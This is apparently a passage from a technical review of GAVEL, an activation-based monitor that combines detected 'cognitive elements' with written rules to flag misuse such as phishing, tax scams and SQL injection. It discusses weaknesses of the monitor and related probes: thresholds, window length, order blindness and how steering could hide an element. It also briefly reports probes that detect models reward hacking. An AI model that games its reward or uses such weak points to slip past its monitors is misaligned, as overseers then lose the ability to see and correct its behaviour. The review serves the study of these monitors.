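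Running a probe can slightly reduce a busy service's output. With 64 simultaneous users, Reflection's probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, normally runs observe-only probes outside the path that generates the reply. A slow probe then loses data instead of delaying the user, but the lost data could include the passage that mattered.

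Companies have also begun to use probes to monitor models' own behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a model that reviews the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

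### GAVEL's objections to trained probes

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that detectors trained on examples of misuse raise too many false alarms, need a new dataset for every policy, and can't show why they raised an alarm.

The GAVEL paper argues that a detector trained on a broad hate speech dataset will raise false alarms on harmless discussion of ethnic cultures, the problem shown in the two-number example. Defenders of trained probes can reply that the fault is in the training examples and can be fixed by adding harmless conversations on the same subject. Kramár and colleagues did this with security questions that experts had chosen for their resemblance to attacks. Their probe raised fewer than half as many false alarms on such questions as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

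That still left it flagging one harmless security question in fifteen. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless science requests than its text classifiers did. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. In practice, the defenders' answer is to add a second stage that checks the text. This concedes much of the complaint about probes used alone, but it also makes the complaint matter less, because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computation. The probe can also contribute to the final score, and in Anthropic's system it carries 55% of the weight.

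Several results suggest that a new probe can need little training data. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probe by adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, worked on detecting spam and dishonesty. When positive examples were few, adding thousands of negatives generally made better use of each positive than training on equal numbers of both. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that prompting the model about the task before reading its activations helped most when training data was scarce.

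But the best probe is also the one with the most data. Reflection's was still improving at a million labelled passages. Language models labelled them by working through a fixed series of questions about the company's policy, so a change of policy would take mainly computing time rather than human labour. It would still require new labels and retraining, which is why this complaint holds up best of the three. Alfano and colleagues accept that a new harm, such as help with biological weapons, needs its own data, policy and tests. They hope eventually to build a probe that an operator can prompt with a new policy, which suggests that retraining is still a burden.

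The complaint that probes don't explain their results is fair for those trained with one label per conversation, which may report "hate speech" without showing which part of the text set them off. Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe twice, once with a label for each passage and once with a label for each session. They measured how well each version picked out harmful requests at low false positive rates, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version with passage labels scored 0.90, and the other scored 0.64. A probe can therefore point to the right passage if its builder labels each passage in the training data.

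Knowing where an alarm came from doesn't explain why it was raised, but defenders can have a language model give the reason. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying, giving the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

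A sentence like that describes the conversation, which is often all a reviewer needs. It doesn't explain what triggered the probe, because it was written without using the probe. An engineer whose scam probe keeps flagging accountants' conversations still has to guess what the training examples lack, add it, and retrain the probe.

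## The case for rules over small elements: how GAVEL reads a model

GAVEL detects the parts of every harm separately and combines the results using written rules. For example, a monitor built this way could have one detector for threats and another for tax, and raise an alarm only when both respond. It would flag a scammer who threatens people over their taxes but not an accountant, and training it would not require accountants' conversations.

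In their slides, Pankajakshan and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour "emerges from combinations of smaller patterns", which labels like "harmful" and "harmless" are too coarse to capture. GAVEL's rules for nine misuse categories use 23 such patterns, 14 of which appear in more than one rule. Suppose criminals start using chatbots to pose as an employee's boss and ask for gift cards. GAVEL's detector is already trained to recognise pretending to be human, telling someone to buy something, and gift cards as a means of payment, so an operator could try to cover the new scam by writing one more rule. An operator with a separate probe for each harm would have to train a new probe.

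Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) described a similar system in *ActivationReasoning* three months before the GAVEL paper came out, though the two groups may well have been working at the same time. Their system starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features match a concept that people recognise. If none matches the Golden Gate Bridge, a rule can infer it from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". Pankajakshan and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train and may not contain the concept that a policy needs. In GAVEL, someone instead picks the concept first and then produces examples of it.

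The best evidence on whether small parts and simple logic are enough comes from a system other than GAVEL. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built rules over sparse autoencoder features for 24 classification tasks, using Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each rule combined fewer than four features on average, using "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of". The rules averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that used 16,000 features and 83.8% for the best ordinary probe.

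The average combines different results for two kinds of task. On 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text, such as recognising spam, the tiny rules beat the 16,000-feature classifier by 2.6 percentage points. On 11 tasks where the answer depends on how things relate to each other, such as whether two sentences mean the same, the rules trailed it by 5.6 points. The rules also had the advantage of using every layer and every token, while the other classifiers used one layer at the final token. With equal access, the rules trailed by 7.6 points overall. None of the tasks involved monitoring a live model for misuse.

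A harmless conversation can contain the same elements as misuse. If a user pastes in a threatening letter from a fake tax inspector and asks whether it is genuine, the conversation contains both a threat and a mention of tax. It is harmless only because of who is threatening whom. GAVEL's designers try to handle this by defining many of the elements as things the model does, not just things that come up in the conversation.

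### The 23 cognitive elements

These parts are GAVEL's cognitive elements. An element can be an instruction the model gives, a task it carries out, a way it behaves or a topic it deals with. A single token can have several elements or none.

| Group | Elements |
| --- | --- |
| Directives to the user | Buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
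| Tasks | Create content; build trust; craft SQL queries |
| Behaviours | Engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; masquerade as human; sycophantic; conspiratorial |
| Topics | Taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnoracial identity |

Each element has a one-line definition. "Grant or approve" means telling the user to give permissions or access, such as remote control of a computer. "Masquerade as human" means adopting a human persona, including experiences, emotions or memories. "Payment tools" covers gift cards, cryptocurrency, wire transfers and payment apps. "Build trust" covers only building false credibility or rapport.

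The element "Incorrect SQL syntax" actually covers suspicious SQL, even when the syntax is valid. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and an SQL injection is an attack that smuggles commands into a database, often through a web form. The element's definition includes conditions that are always true, such as 1=1, which are valid SQL but which attackers use to get past a login check.

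Most of the elements are harmless alone, but "spread hate speech" is close to the kind of broad category that GAVEL is supposed to replace. The racism rule narrows it by also requiring that the model is creating content and that the subject is ethnicity or race. But a single detector, trained on a few hundred examples, still has to identify the hate speech itself. Breaking harms into parts helps much more with scams, because telling someone to send money, talking about gift cards and being affectionate are each ordinary on their own.

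Choosing the size of an element takes judgement. If elements were very narrow, a hate speech rule would have to list every variety of hate speech, while very broad elements would bring back the false alarms of the old categories. Pankajakshan and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete misuse, such as a particular phone scam, and defining a small number of elements that capture it. They base this advice on experience and don't test it against other ways of dividing up the same harm.

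### Getting the model to produce an element

For each element, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts, which they call an excitation dataset. The one for "threaten" contains sentences like "You will regret this unless you pay me." They used 80% of the texts for training and kept the rest for checking. The 23 elements needed 6,900 texts in total, most of them presumably about a sentence long. For comparison, they trained a conventional activation classifier on the nine misuse categories, which took 9,000 complete conversations.

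Pankajakshan and colleagues tried feeding each text to the monitored model and saving the activations, but these were often only weakly related to the element. A plausible reason is that when the model processes a threat, its activations also represent the grammar, the people mentioned and what might come next.

The researchers therefore ask the model to revise a text while thinking about an element. For threats, the prompt is "Think about making threats while revising the following", followed by the text. They save the activations for the tokens the model writes, not the ones it reads. This method produced more accurate detectors than feeding in the text alone or asking for a revision without naming the element.

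The technique adapts one from Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on representation engineering. GAVEL uses the instruction only to collect training data. Once deployed, the detector reads the model's activations during ordinary conversations, with no added prompt.

This difference between training and use could cause a problem because every training example for "threaten" has the words "making threats" in the prompt, and attention can carry traces of them into the revised text. A detector could do well on such examples just by detecting those traces. The traces alone would also make the full instruction look better in a comparison on held-out texts wrapped in the same instruction. Stronger evidence comes from whole conversations in which no instruction names the element. The finished detector works on these, so it must have learned more than the prompt.

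*What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes probes trained more carefully to rule out such shortcuts. Each probe detects one of four concepts and was trained on pairs of examples with matching sentence structures, so it can't succeed by relying on sentence structure. The probes could also track a concept as it grew stronger and weaker through a text, which GAVEL's detector needs to do.

A model that revises "You will regret this unless you pay me" is editing a threat rather than making one. The detector probably learns what activations look like when the model writes threatening words for any purpose, including a novelist's dialogue. The definitions describe what the model is doing, but the training examples don't contrast doing it with writing about it. Rules can partly compensate by also requiring other elements.

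### Which activations the detector reads

GAVEL reads the attention outputs, which carry a token's context. For Mistral-7B, the model in most of its tests, it takes them from layers 13 to 26 and joins them end to end:

$$r_t = \left[\,a_t^{(13)},\ a_t^{(14)},\ \dots,\ a_t^{(26)}\,\right]$$

Here $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the attention output for token $t$ in layer $\ell$. There are 14 layers and each output has 4,096 numbers, so the detector receives

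$$14 \times 4{,}096 = 57{,}344$$

numbers per token. Many earlier methods average the layers instead, which gives a much shorter vector but loses the information about which layer a signal came from.

Pankajakshan and colleagues chose the layers by comparing detectors trained on four blocks of consecutive layers. Layers 13 to 26, in the middle and later part of Mistral's 32, gave the best combination of detection and false alarms. Earlier research on other models had pointed to roughly the same region.

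*GateWatch* gives some independent support. Its selection procedure could pick features from any of Gemma's 42 layers, and 64% of its picks came from layers 15 to 26. Spanioli and David also found that their rules did better with access to more of the model, averaging 72.8% accuracy with one layer at the last token, 77.1% with every layer at the last token, and 79.3% when they could also use earlier tokens. Both gains fit GAVEL's decision to read several layers at every token. However, *GateWatch*'s features came from 40 of the 42 layers, so GAVEL may be missing something useful by ignoring more than half of Mistral's layers.

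The choice to read attention outputs is based on a test that compared them with what the GAVEL paper calls hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward step. Both versions used the same layers. The table gives the main results, including two averages that exclude the racism category. The false positive rates for single categories were measured on harmless conversations about the same subject.

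| Measure | Hidden states | Attention outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average TPR, nine categories | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Average TPR without racism | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| TPR, racism | 31% | 100% |
| TPR, SQL injection | 98% | 94% |
| FPR, e-commerce scams | 47% | 14% |
| FPR, racism | 6% | 9% |
| FPR, general benign data | 20.4% | 1.0% |

Attention outputs are clearly better overall, but the racism result accounts for about half of the gap in TPR. It looks like a fault in one element. The rule for anti-LGBTQ content is the same as the rule for racism except for its topic, and the hidden-state detector caught 95% of those conversations. The likely culprit is therefore "ethnoracial identity", and a badly chosen threshold for that one element could have been enough. (Being able to trace a failure like this is a real advantage of using small parts. A single probe for racism would have given no such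 clue.)

The fall in false alarms on general benign data, from about one conversation in five to one in a hundred, is harder to dismiss. Pankajakshan and colleagues conclude that cognitive elements are easier to find in attention because it carries information about how the model interprets a token in context. That may be right, but the hidden states also had four times as many numbers per layer as the attention output. With only 240 training texts per element, a detector with a much longer input is more likely to learn accidental patterns. A comparison with the feed-forward step's final output, which is the same length as the attention output, would separate the two explanations.

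The test is also a poor guide to how well the finished system works. The attention version flagged 14% of the harmless e-commerce conversations in this test, while the paper's main results give 0% for the same category. The two tests must have differed, perhaps in the training run or the thresholds.

### The detector

GAVEL uses one network for all 23 elements. It reads tokens in segments of five, because an element like a threat usually takes more than one token to express. The network has three layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design for processing sequences that keeps a running memory. In each layer the memory $m$ is a list of 256 numbers, and for every token the layer updates it by

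$$m_t = (1 - z_t) \odot m_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{m}_t$$

Here $\tilde{m}_t$ is a proposed new memory, which the layer computes from the current token and the old memory. Each number in $z_t$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how far to replace the corresponding number in the old memory. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. If the segment is "pay now or we will", the memory can still hold information about "pay" when the network reaches "will".

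From the last layer's memory, the network computes a separate probability for each element $c$:

$$p_{t,c} = \sigma(w_c \cdot m_t + b_c)$$

This is the simple probe formula again, applied 23 times to the same 256 numbers. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If they did, a token that clearly involved both a threat and tax couldn't score above 0.5 on both.

Each training example is labeled 1 for its own element and 0 for the other 22. The training data includes no ordinary conversations, so the only examples of text without threats are the texts written for other elements. Pankajakshan and colleagues present this as an advantage because nobody has to collect benign data. But the detector is never trained on an example where the right answer is "none of these", which must be the right answer for much everyday text. The researchers don't report what happens if they add such examples.

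An operator also has to decide how high a probability must be before an element counts as present, and even a low error rate can cause trouble over a long conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this point about monitors for AI agents. If a monitor has a chance $p$ of a false alarm at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

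With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, the chance of at least one false positive is already 40%. For GAVEL, a conversation of 2,000 tokens has 400 segments. If the detector wrongly reported "threaten" in one segment in a thousand, it would do so at least once in 33% of such conversations. Requiring a second element with the same error rate would reduce this to 11%, if the two kinds of error were independent. In practice neighbouring segments are far from independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, with so many segments to check, thresholds have to be strict, and GAVEL would raise too many false alarms if a single element could trigger one.

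The researchers set the thresholds using 20 checked conversations per element and 50 conversations from each misuse category, which they kept out of the final test. GAVEL as tested therefore used examples of misuse for calibration, though not for training. An operator who wrote a rule for a new scam could reuse the existing thresholds, but the published results don't measure how much less accurate GAVEL would be.

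### Several elements at once

The way GAVEL labels its training examples could in theory ruin it. Imagine that the dataset for "threaten" contained the sentence "Pay your back taxes today or we will send the police". The label would say that the threat is present and that taxation is not. GAVEL trains the detector with binary cross-entropy, which charges a penalty of $-\ln p$ for an element labelled 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ for an element labelled 0. A detector that gave both elements a probability of 0.9 would be right about both, but its penalties would be

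$$-\ln 0.9 = 0.105 \ \text{(threaten)}, \qquad -\ln 0.1 = 2.303 \ \text{(taxation)}$$

Training would then push the detector towards ignoring tax whenever it found a threat, which is exactly the combination that marks a tax scam.

To avoid this, Pankajakshan and colleagues try to make each dataset isolate a single element, so the threats in the training data shouldn't be about tax. They considered adding examples of combinations but judged that there were too many to cover. Pairs alone would require 253 more datasets. Isolation solves the labelling problem where it is possible, but the detector must then handle combinations that weren't in its training data. Some elements can't be isolated. A malformed SQL query, for example, is also an SQL query, and the rule for SQL injection requires both elements.

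The detector seems able to recognize overlapping elements. The researchers report that in 54% of conversations, more than one element passed its threshold on the same token. They plot three examples, including one in which "engage emotionally" and an element for building trust rise together while the model is grooming a victim. GAVEL also caught 94% of the SQL injection conversations in the test of attention outputs.

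The 54% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The GAVEL paper describes it in one place as a share of the harmful conversations that GAVEL detected, and in another as a share of all conversations in the evaluation set. Each category has 500 harmless conversations and only 150 harmful ones, so if the second description is right, about 40% of the harmless conversations must have had tokens with several detected elements, even if every harmful one did. This wouldn't necessarily be a fault, since most elements are harmless and a chat about shopping could contain several. But nobody labelled the individual tokens by hand, so the figure measures how often the detector reports several elements at once, without showing how often those reports are correct. A detector that confused similar elements would also produce a high figure.

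The problem of overlapping elements may matter less than it appears, because GAVEL's rules normally require each element to appear somewhere in the conversation, not on the same token. If a scammer's chatbot mentions a tax debt in one message and an arrest in the next, the detector has a chance to find each element separately. The good results on whole conversations therefore show that the system can work without detecting overlaps perfectly, but they don't show how well it detects them.

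### Running cost

On a single graphics card, Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token without GAVEL. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds, or about 0.7%, and used about 150 megabytes of memory.

These numbers are plausible given the network's size. With 57,344 inputs, a network of this shape has about 45 million weights, nearly all of them in its first layer. Storing them would take between 90 and 180 megabytes, depending on their precision. The network is about 0.6% of the size of Mistral-7B and far smaller than a judge model, but more than a hundred times bigger than the probe Reflection AI built for Beam.

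The measurement doesn't establish how much GAVEL would slow a busy service. Even Reflection's much smaller probe reduced Beam's output when the two shared a processor, so arithmetic is evidently not the only cause of slowdown. Spanioli and David measured a more extreme case, with 1,000 monitors running at once. With conventional monitors that read every layer and every token, the server kept 66% to 81% of its normal output. It kept 97% to 98% with *GateWatch*'s tiny rules, because *GateWatch* computes only the few features its rules use and shares them between rules.

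GAVEL uses one network for all its rules, so adding a rule would add no weights, and adding an element would add only 257. Pankajakshan and colleagues say that operators can update their safeguards without retraining either the language model or the detector, which is true as long as the existing elements are enough. A policy on medical advice, for example, would need a healthcare element, which isn't among the 23, so the operator would have to produce a few hundred more texts, run them through the model and retrain the detector.

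## How GAVEL's rules are written and when they fire

GAVEL's detector produces 23 probabilities for every token, but a rule needs a plain yes or no for each element over a stretch of conversation. GAVEL therefore compares each probability with a threshold for that element and looks back over a window of recent tokens. It counts an element as present if the element passed its threshold anywhere in the window:

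$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_{u,c} \ge \tau_c \text{ for at least one token } u \text{ in the window} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the latest token, $p_{u,c}$ is the probability of element $c$ at token $u$, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold. The result is a list of 23 ones and zeros. A rule pairs a logical condition on that list, built with "and", "or" and "not", with an action to take when the condition is true. Pankajakshan and colleagues usually let the window cover the whole conversation, so once an element is detected, its entry stays 1 until the end.

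Operators write a rule's action first, then its condition. The sample rules in the slides from Pankajakshan and colleagues begin with "alert if", "steer if" or "stop if". One stops the model when three elements are all present, and in the illustration the model gets as far as "I'm from the IRS, if you don't pay" before GAVEL ends the session. Another steers the model as soon as either of two of those elements appears. If an operator loaded both rules, GAVEL would steer the model when either of those two elements appeared and stop it once all three were present.

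Besides stopping the model, GAVEL can replace the reply with a prepared one or steer the model by changing its activations. Pankajakshan and colleagues evaluated only whether rules fire, because they consider the responses well established. That is reasonable for stopping and replacing, but steering is less straightforward because it alters the same activations the detector reads. Steering could make an element harder to detect without removing the behaviour, and nobody has tested this for GAVEL.

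### The nine rules

| Misuse category | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Phishing | Create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information) |
| SQL injection | Craft SQL queries AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Delusional thinking | Conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR spread hate speech) |
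| Elections | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Racism | Create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR spread hate speech) |
| Tax authority scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | Engage emotionally AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) AND (any of the seven directives OR payment tools) |
| E-commerce scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of the seven directives |

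A rule fires more often when alternatives are added with "or" and less often when requirements are added with "and". The romance rule has enough alternatives that sixteen different sets of three elements can trigger it. One set is affection, a human persona and an instruction to buy something. A companion app whose character says "I thought about you all day, go and buy yourself something nice" would meet that condition. A genuine shop's chatbot would meet the e-commerce condition if it asked for a customer's home address before refunding an order to a gift card. Operators of such services would have to edit these rules before using them, which GAVEL makes easy.

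None of the nine rules uses "not", so when the window covers the whole conversation, a rule that becomes true stays true, and a longer conversation can only add alarms. With "not", the order of detection would matter. Suppose an operator wanted to exempt novelists and wrote "stop if threaten and not create content". If a story opened with a threat, GAVEL might detect the threat a few tokens before it detected the story, and it would stop the model.

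### A phishing message, token by token

Suppose a user asks for a text message from a parcel company, and the model writes "Your parcel is on hold. Click here and enter your card number". The probabilities below are invented, every word is one token, and all four thresholds are 0.60. (GAVEL's real thresholds are set separately for each element.)

| Token | Create content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information | Newly present | Rule |
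| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Your | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | | False |
| parcel | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | Create content | False |
| is | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | | False |
| on | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | | False |
| hold | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | | False |
| . | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.02 | | False |
| Click | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.04 | Click or enter | True |
| here | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.05 | | True |
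| and | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.12 | | True |
| enter | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.31 | Provide or give | True |
| your | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.64 | Personal information | True |
| card | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.91 | | True |
| number | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.93 | | True |

"Create content" joins the list at "parcel". Its probability falls below the threshold at the full stop, but it stays on the list because it has already appeared in the window. At "Click", one of the three alternatives is also present, so the rule becomes true. The two elements that appear later don't change the result. If the operator had chosen an alert and let the model finish, the record of those elements would still help a reviewer see that the message also included a request for card details.

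If the action is to stop, the user is left with "Your parcel is on hold. Click", or slightly more, because the detector processes text in five-token segments. A criminal could easily finish that sentence by hand. The operator could prevent this by holding back each reply until it is complete, but users would no longer see the words appear as the model writes them.

The GAVEL paper contains two versions of this rule. The version in readable syntax has "grant" as its second alternative, but the formula beside it and the table of rules both use the number for "provide or give". These elements differ because a message that asks an employee to approve a login request involves granting access, while one that asks for a mother's maiden name involves providing information. The researchers probably ran the "provide" version, since the formula and the table agree. This small slip shows a weakness of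 writing rules as text. "Grant" is a valid element, so software would load the wrong version without reporting an error, and only a careful reader would notice.

The readable version also labels personal information as a directive, which implies that the model has to ask for it. In the list of elements, it is a topic, defined as the presence of sensitive personal data, so a message that asks for nothing can satisfy the phishing rule. For example, when the model helps a user write a CV, it creates structured content that includes a home address and phone number. The elements "create content" and "personal information" are then both present, which is enough to satisfy the rule. SC Media used these two elements as its examples.

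### The same rule on a harmless invitation

Suppose a librarian asks for an invitation, and the model writes "Join us for our open day on Saturday. Click here to register." This is structured content that tells the reader to click a link, so it satisfies the rule as written. With a stop action, GAVEL would cut the invitation off at about the word "Click".

The phishing rule describes a written message meant to get something from its reader, which also covers most newsletters and appointment reminders. Phishing differs from an invitation because the sender lies about who they are or what the link does, and the rule doesn't mention lying.

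GAVEL might still let the invitation through, because the trained detector determines what counts as "click". In the paper's tests, GAVEL flagged almost none of the harmless conversations related to phishing. Either few of those conversations involved writing a message with a link, or the detector has learned something narrower than the definition, such as pushy demands to click. An operator can't tell which from the rule.

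An operator who wanted the rule itself to exclude the invitation could add another element:

```
alert if task:creating_content AND task:building_trust
  AND (directive:click OR directive:provide)
```

"Build trust" covers attempts to establish false credibility, so the invitation should no longer match. This version also drops personal information as an alternative, so the CV shouldn't match either. However, it might miss the parcel message, which does nothing to win the reader's trust beyond sounding like it came from a delivery company. Whether that counts as false credibility again depends on the detector.

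### Order, distance and speaker

The list of elements has a single entry for "threaten", which is 1 if a threat appears anywhere in the conversation. The entry doesn't record when the threat came, how close it was to the word "tax", or whether the chatbot made it in its own voice or a character's.

Distance matters because a rule can combine elements from far-apart parts of a conversation. For example, someone might ask about a filing deadline in the morning and return to the same conversation in the afternoon for help with a kidnapper's ransom note in a crime novel. Both elements of the tax rule would then be present, although the requests are unrelated. A window of a few hundred tokens would separate them. But a romance scammer may spend many messages on affection before mentioning money, and a short window would no longer include the affection when the request came. The test conversations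 had 7 to 18 exchanges, so they don't test how a window covering the whole conversation would behave over months of chats with a companion app. Pankajakshan and colleagues list better windows as future work.

Order matters for scams too. Scammers usually win someone's trust and then ask for a transfer, while someone who first explains how to make a transfer and later becomes friendly is probably not running a scam. GAVEL's logic treats the two alike. YARA is more flexible because its conditions can count how often a string occurs and compare positions in a file. Pankajakshan and colleagues expect their rule language to develop in a similar way.

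The logic also leaves it to the detector to work out who is speaking. Even if the detector correctly ignores a threat that a user pastes in, the model can repeat a threat to warn about it, as in "A caller may say that police will arrest you unless you pay your taxes in gift cards". The model wrote that whole sentence, which contains a threat, a tax demand and a payment tool. The published definition of "threaten" makes this harder because its examples include legal and tax consequences. An honest chatbot telling a user that late filing brings a penalty comes close to satisfying both halves of the tax rule in one sentence.

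### The elections rule

The rule for elections requires only that the model creates content and that the topic is electoral politics, which covers elections, parties, candidates, campaign activity and partisan viewpoints. The content doesn't have to be false or persuasive, so a teacher's handout on how voting works or a neutral guide to the candidates would match.

This is the right rule for a company that doesn't want its customer-service bot writing about elections at all. Pankajakshan and colleagues say they chose their categories to cover company policies as well as safety. But they also describe this category as propaganda, and the rule can't distinguish propaganda from civics. Adding "persuasion", which their slides include in a diagram of possible elements, would bring the rule closer to that description. The detector would need retraining, though, because persuasion isn't one of the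 23 elements.

One of the paper's tests shows that a rule's results depend heavily on what applies it. Pankajakshan and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to judge the conversations by their text, with and without the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. It flagged none of the harmless conversations about elections without the definitions and 30% with them. GPT-4 may have counted ordinary answers about politics as created content, and the definition hardly rules that out.

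In the same comparison, GAVEL flagged 1%, so its detector applied the same definitions more narrowly than GPT-4 did. This may be partly because the researchers used examples from each misuse category to set GAVEL's thresholds, which could therefore contain information about the intended boundary that isn't in the rule.

### Graded scores

A yes-or-no rule gives an operator little to adjust, so GAVEL can also produce a confidence score. For a rule that requires $k$ elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

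$$S = \big(P(c_1) \times P(c_2) \times \cdots \times P(c_k)\big)^{1/k}$$

For two elements, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their probabilities. If both have a probability of 0.9, the score is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The geometric mean suits "and" because a high probability for one element can't easily make up for a low probability for another. Taking the root also keeps the scores of long and short rules comparable. Three elements at 0.9 have a product of only 0.73, but their score is still 0.9.

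Pankajakshan and colleagues write that the score falls steeply if any required element is missing. This is true of rules with two elements, but the drop shrinks as a rule requires more. With one element at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9, the score is 0.30 for two elements, 0.43 for three and 0.52 for four. With a cutoff of 0.5, a four-element rule could therefore fire with one element almost entirely absent. None of the nine rules requires more than three elements at once, so the problem is more likely to affect rules that other people write later.

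A conversation that doesn't satisfy a rule can also score higher than one that does. If a rule has two elements, both with thresholds of 0.6, a conversation with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.61 satisfies it and scores 0.61. A conversation with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.55 doesn't satisfy it but scores 0.70, so it looks like the more serious violation. Moving the cutoff on the score is therefore not quite the same as making the original rule stricter or looser.

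The formula covers only rules joined entirely by "and". Of the nine, those are the rules for SQL injection, elections and tax scams. The researchers plot detection curves for the other categories as well, so they must have extended the formula in some way. The obvious extension is to use the highest probability among the alternatives. A conversation also has many tokens, and the formula needs one probability per element, for which the highest in the window is again the natural choice. In the parcel message, the highest value for "create content" is 0.77 and the highest among the three alternatives is 0.93, which gives

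$$\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.93} \approx 0.85$$

Scores calculated this way would tend to drift upwards in long conversations, because every extra token is another chance for a high value.

### How broad an element should be

A rule's precision depends heavily on how broad its elements are. Suppose the model creates content in 300 of 1,000 harmless conversations and tells someone to click in 100 of the 1,000. If the two were unrelated, about 30 conversations would contain both. But people who ask for a written message often want a link in it, so the true number could be much nearer to 100. A rule joined by "and" can't fire more often than its rarest element, but it may fire almost as often if the elements tend to occur together.

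A narrower element would reduce false alarms. If "tell someone to click a link or lose their account" occurred in only five of those conversations, the rule could raise at most five false alarms. But the rule would miss phishing that promises a prize. Covering that would take another element, and adding enough elements of this kind would turn GAVEL back into a collection of detectors for particular harms.

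Pankajakshan and colleagues advise starting from one concrete misuse, but this helps only a little. They give "automation of a financial scam over the phone" as a good starting point and "all phone scams" as one that is too broad. These differ only slightly, since most phone scams are financial.

The suggested elements for the phone scam are "masquerade as human", "threaten" and "payment tools". The tax rule that was tested keeps only "threaten" and adds "taxation", so it can catch a caller who never says how to pay or never claims to be human. But it is also more likely to flag a tax adviser who mentions penalties, because it requires only two elements. The three suggested elements would probably have excluded honest advice altogether.

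The researchers' later rule for hidden advertising in medical advice uses broader pieces. It requires healthcare as the topic, either deception or promotion, and either trust building or role playing. "Being deceptive" is nearly as broad as the misuse categories that GAVEL is supposed to replace. Because the rule accepts promotion in place of deception, an openly labelled advertisement for a clinic could match if the detector misclassified ordinary reassurance as false credibility.

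### The objection that logic is too rigid

Some behaviour is a matter of degree, such as a chatbot feeding a user's delusions by agreeing a little more each day. GAVEL's rule for delusional thinking becomes true if the chatbot endorses one conspiracy theory and flatters the user once, even if it spends the rest of the conversation urging them to see a doctor. The rule treats that chatbot the same as one that does both in every message.

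Pankajakshan and colleagues acknowledge that Boolean rules may seem too restrictive for such abstract concepts. But they argue that having to spell out a violation is a strength, because safety-critical settings need definitions that people can inspect. They also respond to the worry that the choice of elements is subjective, saying that each operator can change the rules to suit its own needs instead of accepting one policy for everyone. They propose running GAVEL alongside other safeguards, so it wouldn't have to catch everything. Writing the rules would take work, but they have built a tool that automates much of it.

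The reply is convincing about the rules. Anyone can see from the table that the elections rule covers civics handouts and the phishing rule covers CVs, and can object before a company deploys them. No one could learn what a probe trained on phishing covers by reading its weights. When a rule fires, GAVEL also shows which elements were present and which tokens triggered them. If a tax adviser's conversations keep setting off alarms, an engineer can see that sentences about penalties are triggering the "threaten" element, and can add a condition that day.

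The elements are much harder to inspect than the rules. The paper defines "threaten" in one line, but GAVEL detects it using a network with tens of millions of weights. GPT-4 and GAVEL gave very different results on harmless election conversations despite using the same definitions, so reading the definitions isn't enough to predict what GAVEL will flag. The published definitions also aren't entirely reliable, since the entry for "go somewhere" repeats the one for "download or install". An auditor would need to test each element on labelled examples as well as read the rules. That is still easier than auditing a separate detector for every harm, because "threaten" needs testing only once for all three rules that use it.

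GAVEL's rules currently cannot express order or degree, and testing the elements would not change that. Spanioli and David's rules had a similar weakness on tasks about how things relate to each other. GAVEL's designers could address part of this by adding counts and sequences, as in "build trust at least five times, then payment tools". Such a rule would still be readable, but its author would have to justify choosing five.

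## Does GAVEL raise fewer false alarms?

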